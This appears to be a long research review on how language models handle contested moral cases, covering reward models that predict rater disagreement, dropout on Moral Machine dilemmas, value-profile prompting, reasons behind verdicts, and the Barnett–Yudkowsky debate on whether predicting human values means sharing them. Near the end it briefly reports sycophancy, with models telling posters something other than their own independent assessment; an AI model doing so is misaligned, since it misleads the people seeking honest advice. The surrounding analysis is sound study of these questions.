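Developers often have a judge model explain its reasoning before it gives a score. This narrowed the distribution of its judgments in every setting Wang and colleagues tried. When GPT-4o scored single MT-Bench answers, the average standard deviation fell from 0.116 to 0.041 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers suggest that a judge loses its initial uncertainty once it commits to one line of reasoning.

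Disagreement between models may predict which cases will divide people better than one model's uncertainty does. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 13 models labeled texts that human coders had also labeled, and the models disagreed with one another much more on the texts that divided the coders. This fits Sachdeva and van Nuenen's finding that more models cleared a forum poster of blame when a larger share of commenters did.

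Giving a model a way to express doubt also helps. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* let models answer "hard to say", and most of them differed from human annotators most often by giving that answer when the annotator took a side. The models in the kidney study almost never chose a similar option. Models can therefore be too hesitant on one task and too firm on another, so a low rate of "undecided" answers is by itself weak evidence of how much doubt a model could report.

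### Reward models that predict disagreement

Zhang and colleagues tested whether raters tend to disagree about which of two answers is better when an ordinary reward model gives both almost the same score. They used 500 held-out pairs from each of their two collections and measured AUROC, the probability that a test ranks a randomly chosen diverging pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen agreed one. Guessing scores 0.5.

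| Reward model | Sign of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork (27B) | Similar scores | 0.49 | |
| Nemotron (70B) | Similar scores | 0.40 | |
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | Similar scores | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | Similar scores | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Predicts the average rating, majority labels | Similar scores | | 0.49 |
| Predicts the average rating, all labels | Similar scores | | 0.48 |
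| Mean and variance, earlier training method | Similar means, wide spreads | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Mean and variance, new training method | Similar means, wide spreads | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Predicts the share of each rating | Both extremes likely | | 0.65 |

All the ordinary models scored slightly below chance. If strongly diverging pairs were as common in the test as in the full collections, each set had about 55 to 75 of them, which gives each figure a standard error of about 0.04. Most of the ordinary models are therefore indistinguishable from guessing, and only Nemotron seems to be truly below chance. A below-chance score could arise if the test's agreed pairs include some that raters agreed were tied, because similar scores are a better sign of a tie than of a dispute.

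The mean-and-variance models treat the reward for answer A as a normal distribution with a mean μ_A and a standard deviation σ_A. The mean represents how good raters find the answer on average, and the standard deviation how much they differ. The difference between two answers' rewards is then also normal:

r_A − r_B ~ N(μ_A − μ_B, σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B)

The correlation ρ accounts for raters judging similar answers similarly. Zhang and colleagues set it to the share of raters who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a constant between 0 and 1. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. The area under the curve in each region is the predicted share of raters giving that label, and training moves these predictions towards the actual shares.

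Suppose μ_A is 0.5 higher than μ_B and ρ is 0. If both standard deviations are 1, the model predicts that 50% of raters prefer A, 26% call a tie and 24% prefer B. If both are 0.3, it predicts that 50% prefer A, 49% call a tie and 1% prefer B. An ordinary reward model would score A 0.5 above B in both cases. Zhang and colleagues computed |μ_A − μ_B| − λ(σ_A + σ_B), with λ tuned on separate examples, and flagged pairs with low values as divisive.

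The new models predicted which answer raters preferred as accurately as the ordinary ones (66% and 68% on the two collections), so learning about disagreement did not reduce accuracy. But an AUROC of 0.62 is still poor, since a detector with that score would rank a pair that divides raters above one they agree on about five times in eight. The model that predicts the share of each rating does slightly better. It flags an answer when it gives high probability to both the lowest and highest ratings, which comes closer to detecting two opposed camps than a wide normal curve does.

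The same model picked out WildBench requests that some chatbots had complied with and others had refused. This is encouraging for requests that involve values, but Zhang and colleagues labeled only the model's top 50, so it isn't clear how common such requests are in the rest of the benchmark.

### Firmness on the Moral Machine

The most direct study of uncertainty on moral dilemmas, *Dropouts in Confidence* (Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues, 2026), uses the Moral Machine, a large online experiment in which people chose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. The study tested 32 open models on 1,000 generated scenarios for each of nine dimensions, such as age, species, the number of lives at stake, and whether the car acts or stays on course. It measured each model's confidence by the gap between the probabilities the model assigned to the two options.

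People strongly prefer to save more lives, but they are much less certain whether the car should intervene. Most models were about equally confident on both. Confidence depended more on the model than on the dimension or how much people disagree about it. Gemma models were mostly firm and Llama models mostly unsure.

Kwon and colleagues then made the models noisier by switching off a random 5% or 10% of their attention weights, which determine how much each word draws on the others, while the models answered. Engineers normally use this technique, called dropout, only in training. The researchers measured how strongly each model favored one side of each of the nine dimensions, and how far these preferences were from the human ones. With 10% dropout, 24 of the 32 models moved closer to human preferences and seven moved further away. The distance fell from 0.70 to 0.55 for Llama 3.1 70B and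 from 0.69 to 0.52 for Llama 3 70B.

Kwon and colleagues conclude that lower confidence brings models closer to human preferences, but their own measurements don't quite support this. They split uncertainty into parts:

- Total entropy is the entropy of the model's average answer over all scenarios, H(E[p]).
- Conditional entropy is the average entropy of its answers to individual scenarios, E[H(p)].
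- Mutual information is the difference between the two.

A model that puts all its probability on "1" for half of the scenarios and on "2" for the rest has a total entropy of 1 and a conditional entropy of 0. A model that splits its probability evenly on every scenario has 1 for both. Conditional entropy therefore measures uncertainty about individual dilemmas, and dropout left it almost unchanged. Dropout raised total entropy, and with it mutual information, because the models' answers were spread more evenly between "1" and "2". This may be because dropout weakened a tendency to pick the same number.

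The distance also compares average preferences, so it can't show whether a model is uncertain about the scenarios that divide people. Random noise might shrink the distance just by weakening preferences that were too strong, and Kwon and colleagues report no comparison with a judge that chooses at random. They checked 100 answers from one small model, Qwen3 1.7B, against the choices of three people. Dropout reduced the mean squared error from 0.369 to 0.263, but always answering "fifty–fifty" would have given an error of at most 0.25.

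The researchers' use of dropout made some models worse on particular dimensions, such as age and species, and they say models should ideally learn moral uncertainty from training data instead.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) looks for distinct patterns of preference in Moral Machine choices. The human choices include a dominant pattern of protecting the vulnerable and another of protecting people of high status. Gemma 4 31B matched only the dominant one. The two main patterns in Gemma 3 12B's choices matched neither human pattern. Gemma 4 31B was the most one-sided of the models on these dilemmas, but its preferences among jokes were the second most varied of seven models.

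### Dynamic Moral Profiling

Russo and colleagues tried to make models' verdicts vary as people's do by changing the prompt. Their method, Dynamic Moral Profiling, builds on the 60 values they had found in the reasons people gave for their forum verdicts.

1. They counted how often each value appears across all the human reasons.
2. For each topic, they fitted a separate distribution over the values, based on a Dirichlet distribution centered on the overall counts. A Dirichlet distribution generates sets of proportions that add up to 1, and a number called α controls how far a topic can depart from the overall counts.
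3. For a dilemma with 32 human verdicts, they drew 32 value profiles from its topic's distribution. A profile is a short list of values with weights, for example three values whose weights add up to 1.
4. They ran the model once per profile, with instructions to base its verdict entirely on those values and to give a reason.

The profiles contain no verdicts, and two dilemmas on the same topic draw on the same pool of profiles, so any difference in how their verdicts split must come from how the model applies the values to each story. If autonomy and family loyalty both favor the narrator, nearly every profile will lead to the same verdict, but if they conflict, the verdicts will divide. This is a plausible way to find contested cases because it tests whether the verdict changes when the priorities do.

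The average gap between the human and model shares fell from 22 points, for the council of ten models, to 8. On the dilemmas nearest an even split, it fell from 31 points to 5. The table compares these results with those of imaginary judges, using the same assumptions as for the earlier forum results.

| Judge | All dilemmas | Consensus 0.5–0.6 | Upper four bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of ten models | 22 | 31 | 20 |
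| Dynamic Moral Profiling | 8 | 5 | 9 |
| Flips a coin every time | 26 | 8 | 30 |
| Splits its runs exactly in half | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| Answers in human proportions | 8 | 10 | 7 |

The 5-point gap on low-consensus dilemmas is no evidence that the method tracks human opinion there. A judge that split its runs exactly in half on every dilemma, without reading any of them, would do just as well. The gap is also smaller than 32 independent runs can normally produce. Even if a judge's answer probabilities exactly matched the human split, chance variation between runs would leave an average gap of about 7 points. Russo and colleagues may have averaged over repeated runs, as they did with ten random seeds in a side test, but then the gap for a judge that answered at random would also fall towards 5.

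The results in the other bands are much more informative. There, a coin-flipper would miss by 30 points, while the profiles missed by about 9, close to what a judge answering in human proportions would get. The model must have given lopsided verdicts where people agreed and mixed ones where they didn't. Varied instructions alone don't seem to be enough to produce this pattern. When Russo and colleagues built profiles from the six broad categories of moral foundations theory, a psychological account of the sources of moral judgment, the gap was no smaller than with the existing baselines.

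The 8 points are probably somewhat optimistic, because Russo and colleagues report the result for α = 10, the best of five settings on these dilemmas. The other four gave gaps of 11.6 to 18.2 points, still smaller than the council's 22. The value counts also came from reasons that people gave for these same dilemmas. On 300 new dilemmas from the forum, which are a fairer test, the gap was 11 points, less than half the council's 24. However, Russo and colleagues don't break this result down by consensus. To show that the method works on contested cases in particular, they would have to check whether the model leans the same way as people on a dilemma that splits 60 to 40.

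The method needs one run per simulated person, so training a model to reproduce the spread of human answers might take less computation. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, found that trained models could match human answer distributions on unseen questions in the same domain. How well this carried over to other topics depended on how closely they were related to the training topic, and some models unexpectedly got worse in other ways, such as losing creative ability. When Dickerson and colleagues trained models on kidney decisions, the models learned to flip coins, but mostly for the wrong patients.

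Someone who asks a chatbot for advice usually sees one reply, so a good spread over 32 runs doesn't help them. Russo and colleagues therefore made a version that merges several profiles into a single answer covering a range of reasonable views. When 100 people each compared merged and ordinary answers to five dilemmas, they preferred the merged answer 51.6% of the time. Russo and colleagues report this as statistically significant (p = 0.032), but with 500 comparisons the standard error is about 2.2 points, and a simple binomial test gives a p-value of about 0.5. Participants did rate the merged answers 0.35 points higher on a seven-point scale for reflecting multiple reasonable perspectives, but this barely affected which answer they preferred.

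## What matching verdicts show about shared values

Some writers on AI risk treat agreement between models and people as evidence about how hard it will be to make a very capable AI system pursue what people value. If ordinary chatbots already judge conduct much as people do, the problem may be easier than it once looked. The strength of that inference depends partly on which cases the agreement comes from.

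### The argument from ordinary good sense

A much-discussed version of the argument is Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong. Barnett was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone.

Barnett reads Yudkowsky and others as expecting two separate difficulties: specifying a function that scores outcomes roughly as a person would, and getting a system to care about that function. The first looked hard because human values are complex. In one of Yudkowsky's essays, someone wishes for their mother to be farther from the center of a burning building, and as Barnett recalls it, the genie throws her out. The wish left out nearly everything the person wanted, including that she survive unhurt.

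Barnett argues that GPT-4 made the first difficulty look much smaller. It usually gives a sensible answer when asked whether an outcome is good, "with fidelity approaching an average human". Its answers are also in text that people can read and could in principle connect to another system, which makes them more useful than knowledge hidden inside the model. Barnett's standard was "about as good as humans", and he said he was not claiming that GPT-4 cares about human values. A year later he stood by the argument but regretted his wording. He restated his main point in terms of behavior, saying that language models usually do what their users mean, while the systems in older thought experiments would follow a badly worded goal literally.

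In the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people approve of. He wrote that the hard part is getting something into a system's preferences, and he compared having it in the system's predictions to having good ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. Another commenter noted that "phone a stranger and ask what's good" is also a short instruction but gets nobody closer to a safe AI. Others answered that a stranger would lack context and be far too slow to consult on every decision, while a language model built into the system has neither problem.

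The commenters also disagreed about whether training can correct bad preferences as well as false beliefs. One argued that reality corrects only a system's false beliefs, since a system that doesn't care about people can be just as good at astrophysics. Another answered that developers choose what training rewards. If half of the training examples reward decent conduct, then training penalizes indecent conduct as much as factual mistakes.

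Contested cases played almost no part in this exchange. Barnett claims only that GPT-4 judges about as well as an average person. In a passage that Barnett quotes, Yudkowsky says he is worried about a system that kills everyone, not about dilemmas on which fairly reasonable people disagree. Showing that a model and a forum disagree about a post that split the forum 55 to 45 would refute neither of them. But contested cases do raise doubt about whether agreement on ordinary cases is good evidence that a model and a person give the same things the same importance.

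### Opposite priorities, same verdicts

Suppose a judge considers only how much an act helps or harms people (H) and how far it keeps or breaks a promise (P), each of which can be positive or negative. The judge weights H by w and P by 1 − w, and calls the act acceptable if the weighted sum is above zero. One judge has w = 0.7 and cares mostly about welfare, while another has w = 0.3 and cares mostly about promises.

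| Act | H | P | Welfare judge | Promise judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a sick friend to the hospital, as promised | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Leaving the friend waiting in order to finish a film | −3 | −2 | −2.7 | −2.3 |
| Missing a promised lunch to pull a child out of a pond | 9 | −1 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| Giving the tuition money promised to a brother to a family whose house burned down | 2 | −2 | 0.8 | −0.8 |

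The judges agree about the friend, the film and the pond, and disagree about the tuition money. When H and P have the same sign, every possible weight gives the same verdict, so a thousand cases like the first two would reveal nothing about a judge's priorities. Even a judge that gave promises no weight would get them all right.

When H and P have opposite signs, the verdict depends on whether w is above or below a threshold, which is 0.1 for the pond and 0.5 for the tuition money. Suppose that H and P have the same sign in 90 of 100 test cases, and that the thresholds of the other ten are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The two judges disagree only when the threshold lies between 0.3 and 0.7, which happens in about four cases. They therefore agree on about 96% of the test, although one gives welfare more than twice the weight of promises and the other does the reverse.

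The example also shows that some consensus cases are informative. If people's weights run from 0.2 to 0.8, everybody approves of rescuing the child, even if it means breaking a promise. A judge that disapproved would have a weight below 0.1, which no person in the example has. Consensus cases in which one consideration heavily outweighs another can therefore show that a judge's priorities lie within the human range. Only a contested case, such as the tuition money, can show where in that range they lie.

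There are signs that real judges can differ in this way, though they don't add up two numbers. In the study by Cao and colleagues, judges that picked different winners still agreed on most comparisons of the answers' individual qualities. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compares models with the decision policies of different organizations. In one domain, it found that models were about equally accurate in their final decisions even though their decision processes matched the policy to very different degrees. Those were organizational decisions, not moral verdicts, but accuracy failed to separate the models for much the same reason.

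### Reasons behind matching labels

A more direct test is to ask people and models for their reasons as well as their verdicts. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) took 500 short items from ETHICS, 100 from each of its five parts, choosing items that seemed to depend on moral considerations rather than on facts or wording. Three raters from a pool of five people with a broadly Central European background judged each item, as did seven models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ChatGPT 5.2 and four smaller open models. On three of the five parts, the raters and models also chose reasons from a fixed list that included harm, truthfulness and promise-keeping.

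The three large models gave the majority label on 88.3% to 88.9% of the items, about as often as pairs of raters agreed with each other (88.1%). With three raters and two possible labels, this pairwise rate implies that the raters were unanimous on about 82% of the items and split two to one on the rest. Machidon and colleagues don't report the models' agreement for each group, so it isn't clear whether the models differed from the majority mostly on the split items.

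The reasons matched less well. The first two rows of the table show overlap, which is the number of reasons both sides chose divided by the number either side chose. The last two rows show the share of pairs that chose the same single reason.

| Reasons given | Raters with one another | Large models with one another | Raters with all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles that a wrong act violates | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
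| Principles that bear on an excuse | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| What is wrong or right with an excuse | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Why someone does or doesn't deserve something | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

Machidon and colleagues conclude that people and models can choose the same label for systematically different moral reasons. But the raters also disagreed with one another about reasons. By these figures, their agreement with the models was 83% to 89% as high as their agreement with one another, so most of the difference between people's reasons and models' reasons reflects ordinary variation among people. The models stand out more for their similarity to each other than for their difference from people.

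The reasons models choose are better evidence about shared values than matching verdicts are. One part of ETHICS pairs a duty with an excuse, and the task is to judge whether the excuse is reasonable. Raters most often described an excuse as irrelevant to the duty (37.9% of their choices), while the large models described it as morally wrong 57.0% of the time and the smaller ones 55.8%. In one item, a person says they needn't pay cash at a toll booth because they stole the car. All three raters and all the models rejected this excuse, but two of the raters called it irrelevant, while every model called it morally wrong.

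This may not reflect a difference in values. Stealing a car is wrong and also has nothing to do with how one pays a toll, so both answers are defensible, and the models may have read the categories differently from the raters. Machidon and colleagues tried only one way of prompting, so they can't rule this out.

The models' neglect of promises is harder to explain away. When raters named principles that bear on an excuse, they chose promise-keeping most often, at 26.9%. Models chose it much less, favoring harm, respect and justice instead. When judging wrong acts, the large models cited respect more often than people did (25.7% against 18.4%) and cited promises and truthfulness less. Most broken promises also hurt or insult somebody, so a judge that gives promises little weight will usually still reach the right label, but it would go wrong where a promise is the only thing at stake. In the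 forum studies, models showed a comparable skew, citing autonomy about four times as often as commenters did.

Machidon and colleagues also found that Claude and Gemini, two of the best models, matched the majority label almost equally often, but Gemini's mix of reasons was considerably further from the raters'. Sometimes a different standard did change the verdict. All three raters thought that someone who had sold a customer a nice truck deserved good word of mouth in return. The large models and both Gemma models labeled this unreasonable, perhaps because nobody had agreed to it.

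### Naming considerations and weighing them

A model that picks one or two reasons may know of many others. Zhu and Lazar (2026) tested this in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* with MoReBench, a benchmark that scores written analyses of dilemmas against checklists by professional philosophers. Each of the 500 public dilemmas has 10 to 30 criteria, and strong models meet only about 60% to 75% of them. Zhu and Lazar point out that the philosophers wrote checklists while the models wrote essays, and essays don't need to mention everything.

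The models therefore wrote checklists too. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, checklists from Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered 83.6% to 89.0% of the philosophers' points, while the same models' essays had covered 68% to 72%. On 100 dilemmas, eleven models together produced 5,748 points missing from the philosophers' lists and omitted 2,542 of the philosophers' points. Nearly half of the models' extra points concerned framing and practical advice, such as connecting the reasons to the conclusion. The models and philosophers were about even on points about consequences.

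Zhu and Lazar then argued that many of the philosophers' criteria were too narrow. MoReBench's instructions call for criteria that most good answers would meet, and GPT-5.4 judged that 44% of the criteria failed this test. After GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote those criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

These results are encouraging, but the measure seems generous. A language model decided whether each point was covered, and Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, covered 81.2% of the philosophers' points. After the rewriting, Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2. Zhu and Lazar take this to mean that even small models have the moral knowledge these dilemmas require. The models may instead earn much of their credit from broad points that fit almost any dilemma. Scoring answers with checklists written for other dilemmas would show how much. Looser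 criteria are also easier for any respondent to meet.

Even on the favorable reading, a checklist shows that a model can name the considerations but gives little evidence of how the model trades them off. In the two-judge example, both judges would list welfare and promises. Zhu and Lazar claim to have some evidence that models can weigh considerations too, but they accept that checklists can't test whether a recommendation follows from the reasons given. They also note that no people wrote essays for comparison, so nobody knows whether a score of 60% is better or worse than a person's.

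The two studies are compatible. Models name most of the same considerations as people when listing everything relevant, but differ somewhat in which reasons they choose as the ones that count. These results fit the idea that models differ from people mainly in emphasis, although the two studies used different tasks and mostly different models.

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. All but one tested verdicts, and 52 compared them with a reference answer, such as the choices of crowd workers. Only 33 asked models for their reasons, and none examined whether those reasons had produced the verdict. Nearly all the papers also presented cases with the morally relevant facts already picked out, which Snoswell and colleagues liken to doing 99% of the work for the model and then testing it on the last 1%.

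Their deeper objection is to the reference answers. They argue that reasonable people can disagree on most moral questions of any complexity, so there is no correct verdict to match. They would ask whether a model is reasonable in the way we expect other people to be. A reasonable model would give verdicts within an acceptable range, support them with good reasons, treat similar cases alike, and make only understandable mistakes.

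### How close is close enough

If reasonable people can disagree about the tuition money, a model that sides with the minority hasn't made a mistake. This is a strong reason not to treat a model's rate of agreement with people on contested cases, whether high or low, as proof of good or bad values. Contested cases can still show which way a judge leans and whether it is consistent. A judge that lets a brother's tuition money go to a family whose home burned down, but not a sister's, is inconsistent, whichever verdict is better.

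Barnett's standard suggests another reply, that a judge whose priorities lie within the human range is good enough. We don't say that a friend who cares more about welfare than about promises has failed to learn human values, and it seems odd to demand more of a chatbot. This standard is reasonable for an assistant that advises one person, and cases like the child in the pond are a good test of it. But a person's friends have different priorities, while everyone who consults the welfare judge will get the same answer to a dispute like the one about the tuition money. Dickerson and colleagues raised this problem about hospitals.

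Falling within the human range also guarantees less about a system that makes plans than about one that judges them. Suppose one plan has H = 9 and P = −3, and another has H = 4 and P = 3. Both judges find both plans acceptable, but the welfare judge scores them 5.4 and 3.7 and would carry out the first, while the promise judge scores them 0.6 and 3.3 and would carry out the second. The more plans a system can choose from, the more its choice will reflect its exact weights. One commenter on Barnett's post raised a similar concern, accepting that current models care about our preferences but doubting that this would survive much stronger optimization.

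Understanding values also differs from acting on them. Snoswell and colleagues, like Yudkowsky, make this distinction, and write that a model's grasp of moral concepts doesn't predict whether it will behave accordingly. They are more hopeful than he is, because they think developers could use the understanding to train better behavior. Another commenter asked how anyone could know that a model merely predicts human preferences and doesn't share them. The question is fair, and probably nobody can settle it at present. Researchers can still compare what a model does in different settings, as *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* did. Its models could blame a poster when acting as independent evaluators, but that didn't determine what they told the poster. Even perfect agreement on a test of contested cases wouldn't show that a model acts on the values it understands.

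### What a judge could do with a split case

Suppose 60% of people think it is acceptable to give the brother's tuition money to the family, and 40% think it is wrong. A judge could give the majority verdict, give each verdict as often as people do, describe both positions, or decline and refer the case to someone else, and each option has a different drawback.

**Following the majority** gives the most agreement with individuals, but it always overrules the other 40%. This matters little if different people lose each time, but if the same religious or political minority loses case after case, the judge never represents its views. It also matters which people the judge counts. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) asks developers to say whether they are trying to match a whole population, a country or region, or a smaller group, because a majority in one may be a minority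 in another. A judge that always names a winner also picks one side, but it may not know which side the majority is on.

Majority verdicts can also contradict one another, a problem Snoswell and colleagues take from social choice theory. Suppose three raters all think the poster is to blame if she promised the money and could afford to pay it. The first believes both and blames her. The second thinks she promised but couldn't afford it, the third thinks she could afford it but never really promised, and neither blames her. A judge that followed the two-to-one majority on each question would have to say that she promised, that she could afford it, and that she isn't to blame, which contradicts the rule all three raters accept.

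Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, use the term distributional pluralism for reproducing the spread of human verdicts. Its drawback is clearest when people want advice. If the poster and her brother each asked such a judge about the money, they would get opposite verdicts 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), and neither would learn that the verdict had been chosen at random. The judge would therefore fail to treat similar cases alike. It would also reproduce the effects of any misreadings and prejudice behind the human votes.

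Sorensen and colleagues call a model Overton-pluralistic if it gives all the reasonable answers to a question, either as a set or in one combined response. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that a society treats as acceptable. For someone deciding what to do about a brother's tuition, this is probably the most useful option, since it shows what the choice depends on. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) mentions the view that current models already do some of this, because long answers tend to include a few perspectives. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, used several models representing different communities and needed another model to merge their answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to do all of this.

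The main difficulty with listing several positions is deciding which to include. Sorensen and colleagues include the reasonable ones, while *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) describes the aim as covering the socially acceptable ones. These aren't the same, because a society can accept an unreasonable view and reject a reasonable one. A list also looks the same whether people split 60 to 40 or 97 to 3, so on consensus cases it would suggest a dispute that hardly exists. Stating the split would solve this, but models' estimates of how people divide on survey questions were often far off. When Russo and colleagues tested merged answers, readers did not clearly prefer them. A list also doesn't work for a system that has to approve or reject something.

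A variation is to let the user choose the perspective, which Sorensen and colleagues call steerable pluralism. Snoswell and colleagues favor this within the bounds of reasonable disagreement, and *Whose Alignment?* describes it as the natural fit for organizations with their own policies. The verdict then follows from values that somebody has openly chosen. However, a poster who wants to hear that she did nothing wrong can choose values that clear her, which would make it easier for a model to side with her.

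A judge can also give no answer and pass the case to a person, an option that none of the three kinds of pluralism covers. This is attractive when the decision is serious and hard to reverse, but it takes people's time, and it works only if the judge can tell which cases to pass on. Suppose a moral judge had 10,000 cases, 2,000 of them contested, and detected the contested ones as well as the best of Zhang and colleagues' detectors did on MultiPref (an AUROC of 0.62). If its scores for both groups were bell-shaped with the same spread, then to catch half of the contested cases it would have to refer about 3,700 cases, about 2,700 of them uncontested.

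The people who receive the case will also disagree. If one person decides the tuition case, the verdict again has a 60% chance of matching the majority view. A panel of three would raise that to 65%, but would take three times as much work.

The judge can first ask the poster whether she had promised the money. This takes less effort than using a panel, and her answer may matter more than anything a panel could add. Only 3 of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed tested whether models can tell when they need more information. Asking can't settle a conflict of values, though, such as the one in the case of the dying mother.
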